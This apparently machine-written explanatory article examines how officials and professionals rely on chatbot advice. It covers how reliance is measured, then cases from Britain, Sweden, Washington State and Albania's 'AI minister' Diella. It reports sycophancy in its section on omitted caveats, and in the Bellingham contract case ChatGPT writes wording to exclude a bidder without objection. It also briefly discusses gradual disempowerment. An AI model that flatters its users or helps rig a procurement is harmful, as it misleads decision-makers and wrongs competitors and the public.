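# Reliance on language-model advice by officials, executives and professionals since 2023

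## What counts as relying on a chatbot's advice, and how it is measured

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions and writes in ordinary language. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot, is a product through which people converse with a language model. Since 2023 politicians, civil servants, executives, doctors and lawyers have asked chatbots about decisions at work, such as whether to approve a scheme, how to treat a patient or what to argue in court. Formally the decision still belongs to the minister who signs the order or the doctor who writes the prescription, but who decides in practice depends on what that person does with the chatbot's answer. The phrase "using AI" covers several quite different ways of using that answer.

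### From consultation to delegation

A minister deciding whether to approve a bypass around a town might type the main facts into a chatbot and ask whether to build it. If she reads the answer and forgets it, she has only consulted the chatbot. She has relied on its advice if she lets it change or settle her decision. For example, the chatbot might favour rejection because the traffic forecast looks too high, and she might go back to the forecast, agree, and reject a scheme she would otherwise have approved. This is not improper, because she checked the reason and it persuaded her. Deference is a narrower form of reliance, in which she rejects the bypass because the chatbot recommended it, without assessing why. If she signs an order under which software approves or rejects every scheme below £5 million, she has formally delegated those decisions, and the software's output takes effect without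 anyone having to be persuaded.

Unlike formal delegation, which produces a document, a gradual shift from relying on a chatbot's advice to deferring to it leaves no record. For example, a minister might check every answer in January, find them sound, and stop checking in March. Her department would then be making decisions differently, but its files for the two months might look identical.

Counting how many people use a chatbot, or how often, is also a poor measure of how closely they follow its advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) treats consulting and following as separate quantities. In its online forecasting game, 69 participants made forecasts about municipal tasks, received numerical advice and then submitted final forecasts. When getting advice from a personal AI assistant took an extra step, some participants never tried and others tried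 and failed. In rounds where participants had advice from both a personal and a workplace AI system, they still gave their own first judgment roughly a third of the weight.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, whereas reliance concerns whether people act on the advice. People sometimes accept advice from a system they have reservations about, so a minister who tells an interviewer that she does not trust chatbots may still be following a chatbot's advice.

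### Summaries that steer

Officials also use chatbots for drafting, fact-finding and summarising. Drafting a letter that states a decision the minister has already made, or finding out how many lorries pass through a town each day, is clerical work that involves no advice. Summarising a 300-page report on one page is harder to classify as clerical.

Suppose a report finds that shops did better in towns that built bypasses, and an annex adds that those towns were already growing faster than the rest. A one-page summary could include the finding and omit the annex without recommending anything or saying anything false. A minister who reads only that summary will probably approve the bypass. Although she has received no advice, the omission has influenced her decision as advice would.

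Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gives some reason to expect this kind of omission. He wrote six scenarios in which two things were correlated but the evidence could not show that one caused the other, and gave them to four leading language models. When the prompt had an academic framing, the answers included a warning about causation in 91.7 to 100% of trials, depending on the model. When the prompt asked for practical help, the range fell to 6.7 to 18.3%. Among the practical prompts that requested a concrete recommendation or a rationale, one response in 200 included the warning. A single follow-up asking the model to reconsider the causal relationship brought the warning back in 71.4 to 100% of cases, so the models were able to produce it. All six scenarios concerned companies adopting generative AI, and no human decision-maker took part, so the experiment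 shows that caveats disappear but does not measure how many decisions change as a result.

Okumura regards the missing caveats as a subtle form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the view its user has shown. He traces this tendency partly to training on human ratings, citing Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people tend to rate answers that match their expectations above accurate ones. The wording of the minister's question can therefore shape the advice. If she asks for help explaining why the bypass is a good idea, she will probably get an answer that supports it.

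### The counterfactual test

The natural test of whether advice mattered is whether the decision would have been different without it. If a minister would have rejected a road bypass anyway, the chatbot's answer did not change the outcome, even if her reasons closely match the chatbot's.

Researchers cannot rerun a ministerial decision, but they can approximate this in an experiment by asking participants for a first answer, showing them the advice, and then asking for a final answer. Psychologists call this the judge–advisor system. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) explains that the first answer is essential because without it a researcher cannot distinguish a person who followed correct advice from one who already held the same view.

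Comparing someone's answers before and after advice only approximates the real counterfactual, which is what they would have decided without it. Suppose the minister leans towards building, the chatbot agrees with her, and she therefore skips the check that would have exposed the bad traffic forecast. Without the advice, she would have checked and said no. But her first and final answers are both yes, so the comparison shows no influence. Such a case is plausible, since *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier research in which people scrutinised an AI system's reasoning less when they agreed with its conclusion. Sycophancy should make such cases more common, because it leads chatbots to agree with their users. The comparison is also impossible when someone consults a chatbot before forming any view, as the minister with her one-page summary does, because there is no first answer.

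### Weight of advice

For decisions that end in a number, researchers measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the minister first estimates the cost of the bypass at £100 million, the chatbot says £140 million, and she settles on £120 million. The weight is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. A weight below 0 means she moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means she went past it. If the advice equals her first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, so the measure cannot be used for advice that only confirms her estimate.

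The weight can also be read as a measure of relative confidence. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, a person starts from an estimate μ, receives advice S, and treats the advice as r times as precise as her own estimate (precision is the inverse of the variance of the error she expects). Her final estimate is then (μ + rS) / (1 + r), and substituting this into the formula above gives a weight of r / (1 + r). A weight of 0.5 therefore fits someone who thinks the advice is as precise as her own estimate, and 0.75 fits someone who thinks it is three times as precise. In judge–advisor experiments going back to Harvey and Fischer (1997), people often move only part of the way toward the advice, a pattern known as egocentric discounting.

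Consulting a chatbot can reduce a human adviser's influence even if the decision-maker thinks no less of that adviser. If a minister thinks her civil servant's estimate is as good as her own, she gives each half the weight. If she then adds a chatbot's estimate and rates it equally, each of the three gets a third.

Weight of advice measures influence, so a weight of 0.5 doesn't show whether the minister was wise to move that far. That depends on whose estimate was closer to the actual cost. She should have moved all the way to £140 million if the bypass ends up costing £150 million, but not at all if it costs £95 million.

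### Two rates for yes-or-no decisions

When the choice is between approving and rejecting a scheme, researchers cannot measure how far someone moved toward the advice, so they count how often people switch answers. They use two rates from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues, which *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) applies to doctors. Relative AI reliance is the percentage of cases in which people who were wrong at first switch to the advice when it is right. Relative self-reliance is the percentage in which people who were right at first keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Both rates exclude cases where following the advice could not have changed whether the answer was right, and an ideal user would score 100% on both.

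Here is an invented record of 100 bypass decisions by one official, on the assumption that hindsight can settle which answers were right.

| First answer | Chatbot's advice | Cases | Followed the advice | Kept the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Right | Right | 54 | no conflict | 54 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | no conflict | 6 |

The official switched to the chatbot's answer in 21 of the 30 cases where he was wrong and the chatbot was right, so his relative AI reliance is 70%. He kept his own answer in 4 of the 10 cases where he was right and the chatbot was wrong, so his relative self-reliance is 40%. The 6 cases where he gave up a right answer to follow wrong advice are over-reliance, and the 9 where he rejected right advice and kept a wrong answer are under-reliance.

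*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes two cruder measures that would give a different impression. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the advice, here 87 of 100, but 60 of those 87 involved no detectable influence. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements that end in a switch, here 27 of 40, or 67.5%. It isolates influence better but does not distinguish good switches from bad ones.

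The chatbot's advice helped the official, raising his right answers from 64 to 79. Suppose the first two rows were swapped, so that in the 40 disagreements the official was right 30 times and the advice 10 times, and he behaved exactly as before, with the same 70% and 40%. His right answers would fall from 84 to 73, a loss of 11, although the same behaviour gained him 15 with the better adviser. Whether a high rate of following advice, or a high weight of advice, is good or bad therefore depends on how reliable the adviser is.

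The table also shows that the official would have done better by always following the advice. In the original version, the advice was right 84 times, so he would have scored 84 instead of 79. He did worse using his own judgment because he could barely tell good advice from bad. He switched 70% of the time when the advice was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong.

In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI advice was correct in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and more than two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. With richer displays of the advice, the share of trials in which participants followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. But they achieved this by following the advice more often, and became no better at spotting its errors. If they had followed every recommendation, the share would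 have been 75%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes reliance loss, which comes from following advice too much or too little overall, from discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell when to follow it. Its reanalysis of an earlier experiment on AI explanations found little reliance loss to begin with, which suggests that such explanations should aim to help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail.

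Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, would produce high relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance close to zero, as Chanda and colleagues point out. Okumura cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), who explain the tendency through limits on attention and find it strongest when people have a lot else to do, as most ministers do. A biased official may do well on average, as the 84 shows, but every mistake in the advice becomes a mistake in his decisions, and he has no way of noticing if the advice gets worse.

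### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would resist the inference that any of this gives a chatbot power. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates capability, what an AI system can do, from power, "the ability to modify one's environment". They break the fear of losing control over AI into two steps, in which growing capability gives AI systems power and that power then escapes human control. They expect capability to keep growing and want to intervene at the first step, by keeping capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. A later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside the systems, where better technical design cannot remove them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues for a similar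 separation in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He writes that Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived if intelligence just meant achieving one's goals across many domains.

On this view, a chatbot that gives excellent advice on bypasses is very capable but has no power, because it cannot sign the order or release the money.

The reply is that advice officials routinely follow is power in practice, whoever signs the decision. Zvi Mowshowitz argues more generally in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that people who hold control in name but cannot exercise it have lost it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* endorses a paper in which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence gradually, without any AI systems coordinating to seek power. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a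 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges Narayanan directly. It describes him as imagining that AI will take over most of the decisions made by a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook, and asks what would be left for human brains to do, though it expresses concern that this misunderstands his view.

Both sides agree that a signature given automatically limits nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor write that requiring a person to approve every AI decision usually either turns that person into a "rubber stamp" or loses out to a less safe arrangement, which is why they prefer audits and monitoring. The two sides still disagree about how many signatures are automatic. A useful variant of the counterfactual test is to reverse the advice instead of removing it, and consider whether the minister would have built the bypass if the chatbot had recommended it. If she would have followed either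 answer, the chatbot's output, or whoever can shape it, controls the decision, even in a year when every answer matches what she would have chosen alone. If she would have caught the bad answer, the limit that Narayanan and Kapoor count on is working. Relative self-reliance comes closest to measuring this.

Admissions can show that a particular official consulted a chatbot, and court records can show that a particular answer went into a decision or a filing unchecked. Surveys can show how many people say they consult chatbots, and usage logs can show what they ask. Experiments can show how much an answer sways people and whether they catch its errors. Field trials can show whether any of this changes decisions in ordinary work.

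## Officials who say they consult chatbots, and the records that test them

### A prime minister's second opinion

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he used chatbots "quite often", if only for a second opinion. For example, he said he asks them what others have done and whether his government should "think the complete opposite". *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) reports that he named ChatGPT and its French rival Le Chat, and that he said other members of his cabinet also used AI in their daily work. After the interview his spokesperson, Tom Samuelsson, said that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots and that Kristersson used them more for a "ballpark".

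Simone Fischer-Hübner, a computer scientist at Karlstad University, warned of the security risks. Samuelsson's assurance only partly addresses that concern, since a question about reversing a policy reveals to the company running the chatbot that the prime minister is considering it, even if the question contains no secrets. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI ethics at Umeå University, said, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." She argued that a chatbot cannot give an objective political opinion and that using one for simple things leads to overconfidence in it.

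Mathias Sundin, a member of Sweden's AI Commission, replied that Kristersson had used AI correctly, because models trained on the whole internet and hundreds of thousands of books are a valuable reference. That is a fair defence of asking what other countries have done, since his staff could check the answer. It doesn't address Dignum's objection, because training on many sources does not make a model's political opinions neutral. The political analyst Elias Rosell wrote that it was only a matter of time before AI became common in politics. That prediction may be true, but it doesn't justify Kristersson's use of AI.

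Dignum's point about votes matters only if the answers change what the government does. Kristersson made the decisions himself, unlike Albania's government, which gave an AI system a ministerial title. Asking a chatbot for the opposite view is also a sensible precaution against sycophancy. But in the remarks Danh quotes, he names no policy that an answer changed or confirmed. His government wanted more AI in public administration, so he had some reason to present himself as a regular user. Once the criticism began, his spokesperson had reason to play down his use.

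### Peter Kyle's seven prompts

Peter Kyle, who then ran Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), told PoliticsHome in January 2025 that he used ChatGPT to understand where innovations came from, and called it a very good tutor. *New Scientist* then requested his whole ChatGPT history under the Freedom of Information Act, which led to the release of his questions. According to The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?*, earlier attempts to get ministers' search histories had failed on the ground that a search does not produce new information.

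The first request also failed. DSIT explained in *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) that the account mixed personal and official chats, that the department legally "held" only the official ones, and that separating them would exceed the £600 cost limit, equivalent to 24 hours of work. It suggested a narrower request for the official chats in plain text. The magazine made that request, and the department published the chats in March.

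DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven prompts. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on and which of those had the most listeners. He asked twice for a definition of digital inclusion, and once each for simple explanations of antimatter and "quantum". He also asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI.

Only the podcast questions sought advice on what to do. Kyle's question about small businesses comes closest to policy. He asked only for causes, and the answer gave ten, including a lack of government support. It then added possible solutions such as grants, subsidies and training programmes, some of which would have cost the government money. No released document shows that he acted on them. The released text is also undated, so an outsider cannot compare the prompts with what the department was deciding at the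 time.

The press described this as a minister using ChatGPT for policy advice, which overstates it, since only one prompt in seven came close to that. He could also have been just trying out the technology, as The New World points out. The government replied that his use of ChatGPT did not replace the comprehensive advice he received from officials, according to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*. Kyle had reason to talk up his use of ChatGPT before the release, because promoting AI was part of his job, and the government had reason to play it down afterwards. The prompts are better evidence than either account, since he presumably typed them without expecting anyone to publish them, but the department decided which of his chats counted as official.

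### Ministers who report no official use

Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, both took up their posts in September 2025. Tech.eu reported in 2026 that neither had used ChatGPT or any other chatbot for ministerial business since taking office, according to the reply to a request made on 23 April. Both had said that they used AI privately. Kendall told the BBC that she used it "personally rather than at work", and the *Telegraph* had reported that Narayan used ChatGPT in a personal capacity for "core research" and background information.

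Their answer may well be accurate, but it depends on where they draw the line between personal and ministerial use. An AI minister who uses a chatbot at home to read up on chip manufacturing could reasonably call that private curiosity, even though it could affect his official decisions. After the ridicule that followed Kyle's release, both ministers also had reason to keep chatbots out of their official work, or to classify borderline cases as personal. The government's carefully limited statement said that the two ministers do not "personally use chatbots" for ministerial business, and that the government uses a range of AI tools to support the work they direct.

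### The aide on the train

On 13 November 2026, a train passenger photographed an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, using ChatGPT on a draft of Burnham's speech to the Welsh Labour conference the next day. Downing Street responded that the aide had "sought feedback on a speech draft that had already been written" (Rowe, *No 10 insists PM writes 'most of his own speeches'*). The Press Association reported that the final speech did not include the chatbot's suggestions (cited in The Straits Times, *PM’s speeches are mostly all his own work, says UK government*).

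The *Mail on Sunday*, which published the photograph, quoted part of the chatbot's answer. The chatbot favoured the second of two passages because it moved from the miners to their families and then to the wider community. In the speech he gave, Burnham spoke about Welsh workplaces and the clubs, choirs and trade unions that grew up around them. The resemblance is weak evidence that the chatbot influenced him, since a draft that already discussed miners and their communities would probably have led to similar remarks anyway.

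Downing Street's denial is hard to test for a different reason. If the prime minister's team had written both passages, the chatbot advised only on which one to keep, and keeping the second would have put none of its wording into the speech. Finding out whether the answer mattered would require knowing which passage the aide preferred before asking. Downing Street had an interest in minimising the episode, while Burnham's opponents had an interest in playing it up. The chairman of Reform UK, Lee Anderson, was soon calling Burnham "AI Andy".

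### A general and "Chat"

In October 2025 Major General William "Hank" Taylor, acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters at an army conference that "Chat and I are really close lately". DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads* treats "Chat" as slang for generative AI chatbots in general, and Taylor names no product in the remarks it quotes. He said he had been working with his soldiers on individual decision-making and was "trying to build models to help all of us". He was especially interested in personal decisions that affect his organisation and its readiness.

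Taylor's remark could mean that he asks a chatbot what to decide, or that he uses one to study how people decide. Futurism's *Fire When Ready* adopted the first reading, printing "Chat[GPT]" and stating that he used ChatGPT to help make military decisions. In The Blaze's *US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI*, an Eighth Army spokesman then said that Taylor used no AI tools for personnel, operational or command decisions, and that he had been describing a "learning and exploratory capacity". The army did not answer when asked whether he had meant ChatGPT.

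Taylor was promoting modernisation at the event, so he may have exaggerated, and his command had good reason to play down his remarks once the headlines appeared. The case shows little more than a general's enthusiasm for chatbots, since none of these accounts identifies an order or an appointment that a chatbot influenced.

### City staff in Washington State

The fullest records come from local government. Reporters from Cascade PBS and KNKX, two public broadcasters in Washington State, asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) focuses on Everett and Bellingham, which responded fastest and most fully. Most of the chats were for clerical work, such as debugging code, formatting spreadsheets and softening the tone of emails. *Seattle mayor pumps the brakes on the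 city’s AI chatbot adoption* (OPB, 2026) reports similar use in Seattle, where some employees had tried ChatGPT without authorisation, mainly for drafting.

Some staff did ask for advice. One in Everett uploaded a draft ordinance on tenant protections and asked what policy questions the city should consider. Another asked where the city's light-rail station should go and got three suggested locations. Sanford (2025), in *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up*, notes that it is often unclear whether staff were relying on such answers or testing the chatbot. Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, said she would not trust a computer with a decision like the station's location.

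Unlike Kyle's prompts, these logs could be compared with the documents the cities later produced. In Bellingham's draft policy on AI, seven of the ten guiding principles appear to be partly copied from ChatGPT's output, though the city's IT director said that staff had vetted it. Everett's council approved updates to the city's long-term development plan that included large paragraphs of ChatGPT's text. While preparing the updates, a staff member had repeatedly caught the chatbot giving wrong figures for how many households in each racial group were struggling with housing costs. The published plan does not appear to contain factual errors.

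In the most telling exchange, ChatGPT analysed 29 public comments on the same plan and reported significant concern about the rapid pace of development. A staff member read the comments, found them broadly supportive of more housing and higher density, and challenged the analysis. If nobody had checked, councillors might have heard that these residents feared growth when most of them wanted it. The exchange is good evidence that some staff do check, but it cannot show how often they fail to, because users tend to complain in the chat only about mistakes they notice, and a conversation with an unnoticed mistake looks normal.

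### The Bellingham contract

One set of logs concerns a city contract that was later signed. KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) reports on an employee who managed the replacement of the city's billing software. While preparing the invitation for bids in March 2025, the employee asked ChatGPT for requirements that would favour one company, VertexOne, over a competitor, Origin SmartCity. The employee later asked for a requirement that would exclude Origin "without explicitly saying so". ChatGPT supplied the wording without objection.

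The final list had 350 requirements, and at least 16 of them matched ChatGPT's output word for word. A committee that included the employee gave VertexOne 275 points and Origin 190. In June the mayor, Kim Lund, approved a five-year contract worth $2.7 million. VertexOne's bid was about $1 million higher than Origin's.

City staff already wanted VertexOne, and the employee relied on ChatGPT for a way to get that result. After demonstrations in February, the employee had written in an email that VertexOne was "by far everyone's strong preference" on the technology. The city would quite possibly have picked VertexOne without a chatbot. ChatGPT's help could still have mattered, because the purchasing manager had already refused to let the employee skip competitive bidding, and a colleague asked to write exclusionary requirements might have refused as well. KNKX found no evidence of a financial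 motive and considered it unclear how much, if at all, the generated wording affected the outcome. Lund urged people to reserve judgment while an independent investigator established the facts.

### What records requests miss

Lund had used both ChatGPT and Claude as mayor, but the requests returned no chats from her or any other elected official in the two cities. She said the service had not saved her conversations because she had not been logged in. She regarded the work as "transitory" and therefore not covered by the state's record-keeping rules, and said she now makes sure to log in.

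The British act can cover private accounts because it includes information that another person holds on a department's behalf, and DSIT applied that rule to Kyle. But a department can hardly search an account it does not control, so it relies on the minister to say what is there. The Scottish Government answered one request by saying it had no chats to release because its ministers had confirmed that they did not use language models for government business. The accuracy of such an answer depends on the ministers' honesty and memory. Denials can also be wrong, as when a British police chief denied that his force had used AI and later had to correct himself.

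The wording of a request can also hide use. Six days after releasing Kyle's prompts, DSIT received a request for chats that ministers had conducted "using government email accounts" since December 2024. DSIT's *ChatGPT history of ministers using government emails* (2025) states that the department held no such information. Kyle may have used a different email address, or his undated prompts may have predated December 2024. Someone who saw only this reply could easily conclude that no minister there had consulted ChatGPT about work.

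Two more replies from 10 April 2025 are hard to reconcile. In one, DSIT (2025) stated that its ministers other than Kyle had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. In the other, DSIT (2025) told someone seeking the prompts of four of those ministers that it held the information, but that releasing it would be too burdensome. Both replies could be true, since the second request also covered other AI systems, but a copying error seems more likely. The refusal mentions material unrelated to Kyle's ChatGPT history, although the requester had not asked about that history, and the same passage appears in DSIT's *Emails and messages relating to a media query* (2025), where it makes more sense.

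Requests for ministers' chats also miss those of the staff who write for them. Mayor Lund's assistant used ChatGPT to draft a letter supporting a grant application by the Lummi Nation, and about half the sentences in the version Lund sent fully or partly matched the output. Mayor Franklin signed a letter to a member of Congress that ChatGPT had written entirely, and could not remember whether her staff had told her. A search of the mayors' own accounts would not have found these letters. Wider requests tend to fail because of their size or scope. DSIT's *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (2025) shows that the department refused a request for its employees' chats, and DSIT also refused one that covered all UK ministers.

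These gaps are probably not random. An official who wants help with a delicate decision has more reason to use a private account, or to stay logged out, than one who wants a definition of digital inclusion. The chats that become public may therefore make officials' use of chatbots look more trivial than it is.

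## AI systems given seats in cabinets and on boards

Some governments and companies advertise AI's role in their decisions by giving a system a formal title. The best-known is Diella, which Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented in September 2025 as a minister in his new cabinet. The title is public, unlike a minister's private chats with a language model, but it doesn't show whether the system changes anyone's decisions.

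### From online assistant to minister

Diella started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the portal through which Albanians obtain state documents and services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which manages the portal, developed Diella with Microsoft. Shehu reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) that the avatar has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. Bisha says she agreed to let the portal use them for a year, and learned of Diella's ministerial role while watching Prime Minister Edi Rama present his cabinet.

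Rama promised that Diella would make public tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* (2025) reports that he went further, saying the AI would be entrusted with all tender decisions. He had good reason to choose procurement. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, the European Commission has repeatedly criticised corruption in its public contracts, and the mayor of Tirana was in detention on suspicion of corruption in awarding such contracts.

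The legal documents were much more modest. President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama prime minister by decree on 12 September and the Council of Ministers by a second decree on 15 September. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) explains that both decrees also made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Rama was therefore legally answerable for Diella from the start. According to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, when the avatar addressed parliament on 18 September, he gave it his own speaking time because the decree had made it part of his responsibilities.

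### The plan for tenders and the 83 assistants

Within weeks the plan for tenders had also become more modest. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), which draws on an October article in *Time*, lists four tasks for Diella: helping to draft the terms of reference, specifying who can bid, setting price limits and checking that bidders' documents are complete and valid. A human procurement expert would review its recommendations at each stage before they became official. That would make Diella an adviser, whereas Rama's original promise had implied that it would be formally given the power to decide.

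An adviser with those tasks could still have a lot of influence, because the eligibility criteria can decide a tender before anyone bids. In Bellingham, ChatGPT worded a requirement to exclude a bidder. An Albanian reviewer might see nothing wrong with a similar requirement unless he knew which companies it ruled out.

In October 2025 Rama also announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 "children", meaning an AI assistant for each member of parliament from his Socialist Party. The assistants would record parliamentary sessions, brief members on what they had missed, draw on knowledge of EU law and advise them on strategic responses during debates. The government expected them to be working by the end of 2026. Although they hold no office, the assistants could affect Albanian politics more than Diella does if members come to use them daily.

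### What Diella has done so far

Diella's documented work is on the portal. In October 2026, Enio Kaso, the government's director for AI, said that citizens could obtain 19 services with a single voice command, according to Tv Klan's *Kryeministri Rama*. In a November video message delivered through the avatar, the government claimed more than 3 million interactions since January 2025 and help in issuing over 160,000 documents, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. These are the government's own figures, and they measure the use of services such as obtaining a birth certificate, which don't involve an official taking advice.

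Nobody has publicly identified a tender that Diella decided or scored. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert whom Shehu interviewed in February 2026, said there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. He added that outsiders didn't know whether anyone had trained it as an independent system. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026), a policy paper published in May, concluded that AKSHI would buy a different AI system for tenders. The agency had not replied to Brojka's questions about how it would buy and monitor that system, or which institution would be liable for the system's errors.

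Brojka also examined the 2024 legal amendments, which allow AI to support electronic auctions, complaint handling, contract monitoring and the drafting of requests for proposals. The uses she lists do not include choosing a winner. She describes the announcement of Diella as political communication bordering on public relations.

Later statements from officials fit her account. In September 2026 the head of the procurement agency said the tender system was still in development and its technical specifications had barely been drafted, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). In November Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which would "soon appear" and concentrate on various procurement processes (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). In the video message that month, the transformation of procurement was still to come.

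According to Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, a December 2025 analysis by the German Council on Foreign Relations found that the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. Koha was summarising a *New York Times* article that cited the analysis, so the claim is third-hand, and it names no tender. Koha's article also says that Diella is expected to assess bidders "soon", which is hard to reconcile with an improvement already made. An expected benefit could easily have been misreported as an achieved one somewhere between the German analysis and the Albanian summary. The statements from Albanian officials deserve more weight, particularly since the government would gain from announcing a successful tender if it had one.

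### The arrests at AKSHI

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption court ordered measures including house arrest against senior officials of AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that the operation covered eight people, including the director and deputy director. Prosecutors allege that a criminal group manipulated the agency's contracts by choosing winners in advance and inflating prices. They have investigated 19 procurement procedures with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026), and on 26 August 2026 police arrested a businessman whom they accuse of being a central figure.

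The allegations also include kickbacks hidden in wine boxes and the kidnapping of a technology entrepreneur to make him withdraw appeals against AKSHI tenders. Prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused by mid-August, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. No court has yet found the allegations to be true.

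Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. The prosecutors' case offers little support for that, since IntelliNews reports that Diella's development was not among the tenders allegedly rigged. The arrests do undermine Rama's argument for an AI minister, that software cannot take a bribe, because the people who choose its data, write its instructions and maintain its servers can. If the allegations are true, the agency in charge of Diella was selling contracts when Rama introduced the AI minister.

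### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the two decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor the law. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

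The majority did not rule on the merits. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), it held that the provisions addressed only the prime minister, and so were not general rules it could review, and that the members lacked standing to bring a dispute over constitutional powers. The decrees survived partly because the majority also found that nothing in them appointed Diella to the Council of Ministers, despite the word "minister". The court described Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently.

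The judgment also describes Diella as a tool for processing data in public tenders. This does not confirm that officials already use it for procurement, because the judges were working from documents to determine Diella's legal status and did not need to establish whether anyone had used it in a tender.

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions, and that presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised and so was more than a matter of image. Their objection has some force, because citizens hear the title and will not read the decree, so many may believe that a machine holds an office which, on the majority's reading, it never received.

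### An adviser, a director and an observer

In 2024 IHC, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, named an AI system called Aiden Insight as an observer on its board. In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National AI System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. Reports from October 2025 described an AI system called SKAI as a voting member of the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, which holds the state's largest companies.

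| System | Title | Formal vote | Decision publicly known to have turned on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diella, Albania | "Minister", under the prime minister's responsibility | None | None identified |
| National AI System, UAE | Advisory member of the cabinet | None announced | None identified |
| SKAI, Samruk-Kazyna | Board member | Yes, as reported | None identified |
| Aiden Insight, IHC | Board observer | None | None identified |

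The last column needs to be read cautiously because cabinets and boards meet in private and rarely publish who persuaded whom. An adviser could often change decisions without outsiders hearing of it. Albania is the only one of the four where officials' statements indicate that the promised decision-making role had not yet begun.

### Why a title is a poor guide to influence

A vote adds less than it seems to. Suppose a board has eight human directors and an AI system with the ninth vote, and decides by simple majority. The system's vote changes the result only if the other eight split four to four. On most boards that is rare, since directors usually settle their differences before they vote. Now suppose that nine human directors favour an acquisition by five to four, and that an AI observer without a vote circulates an analysis beforehand. If the analysis changes the mind of one director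 in the majority, the board rejects the acquisition. To judge the influence of SKAI or Aiden Insight, an outsider would therefore want to know who reads their analysis, at what point, and how often a director changes position afterwards. Whether the system's name appears in the list of directors matters much less. (Human directors also have legal duties to exercise their own judgment, and those apply whatever the system recommends.)

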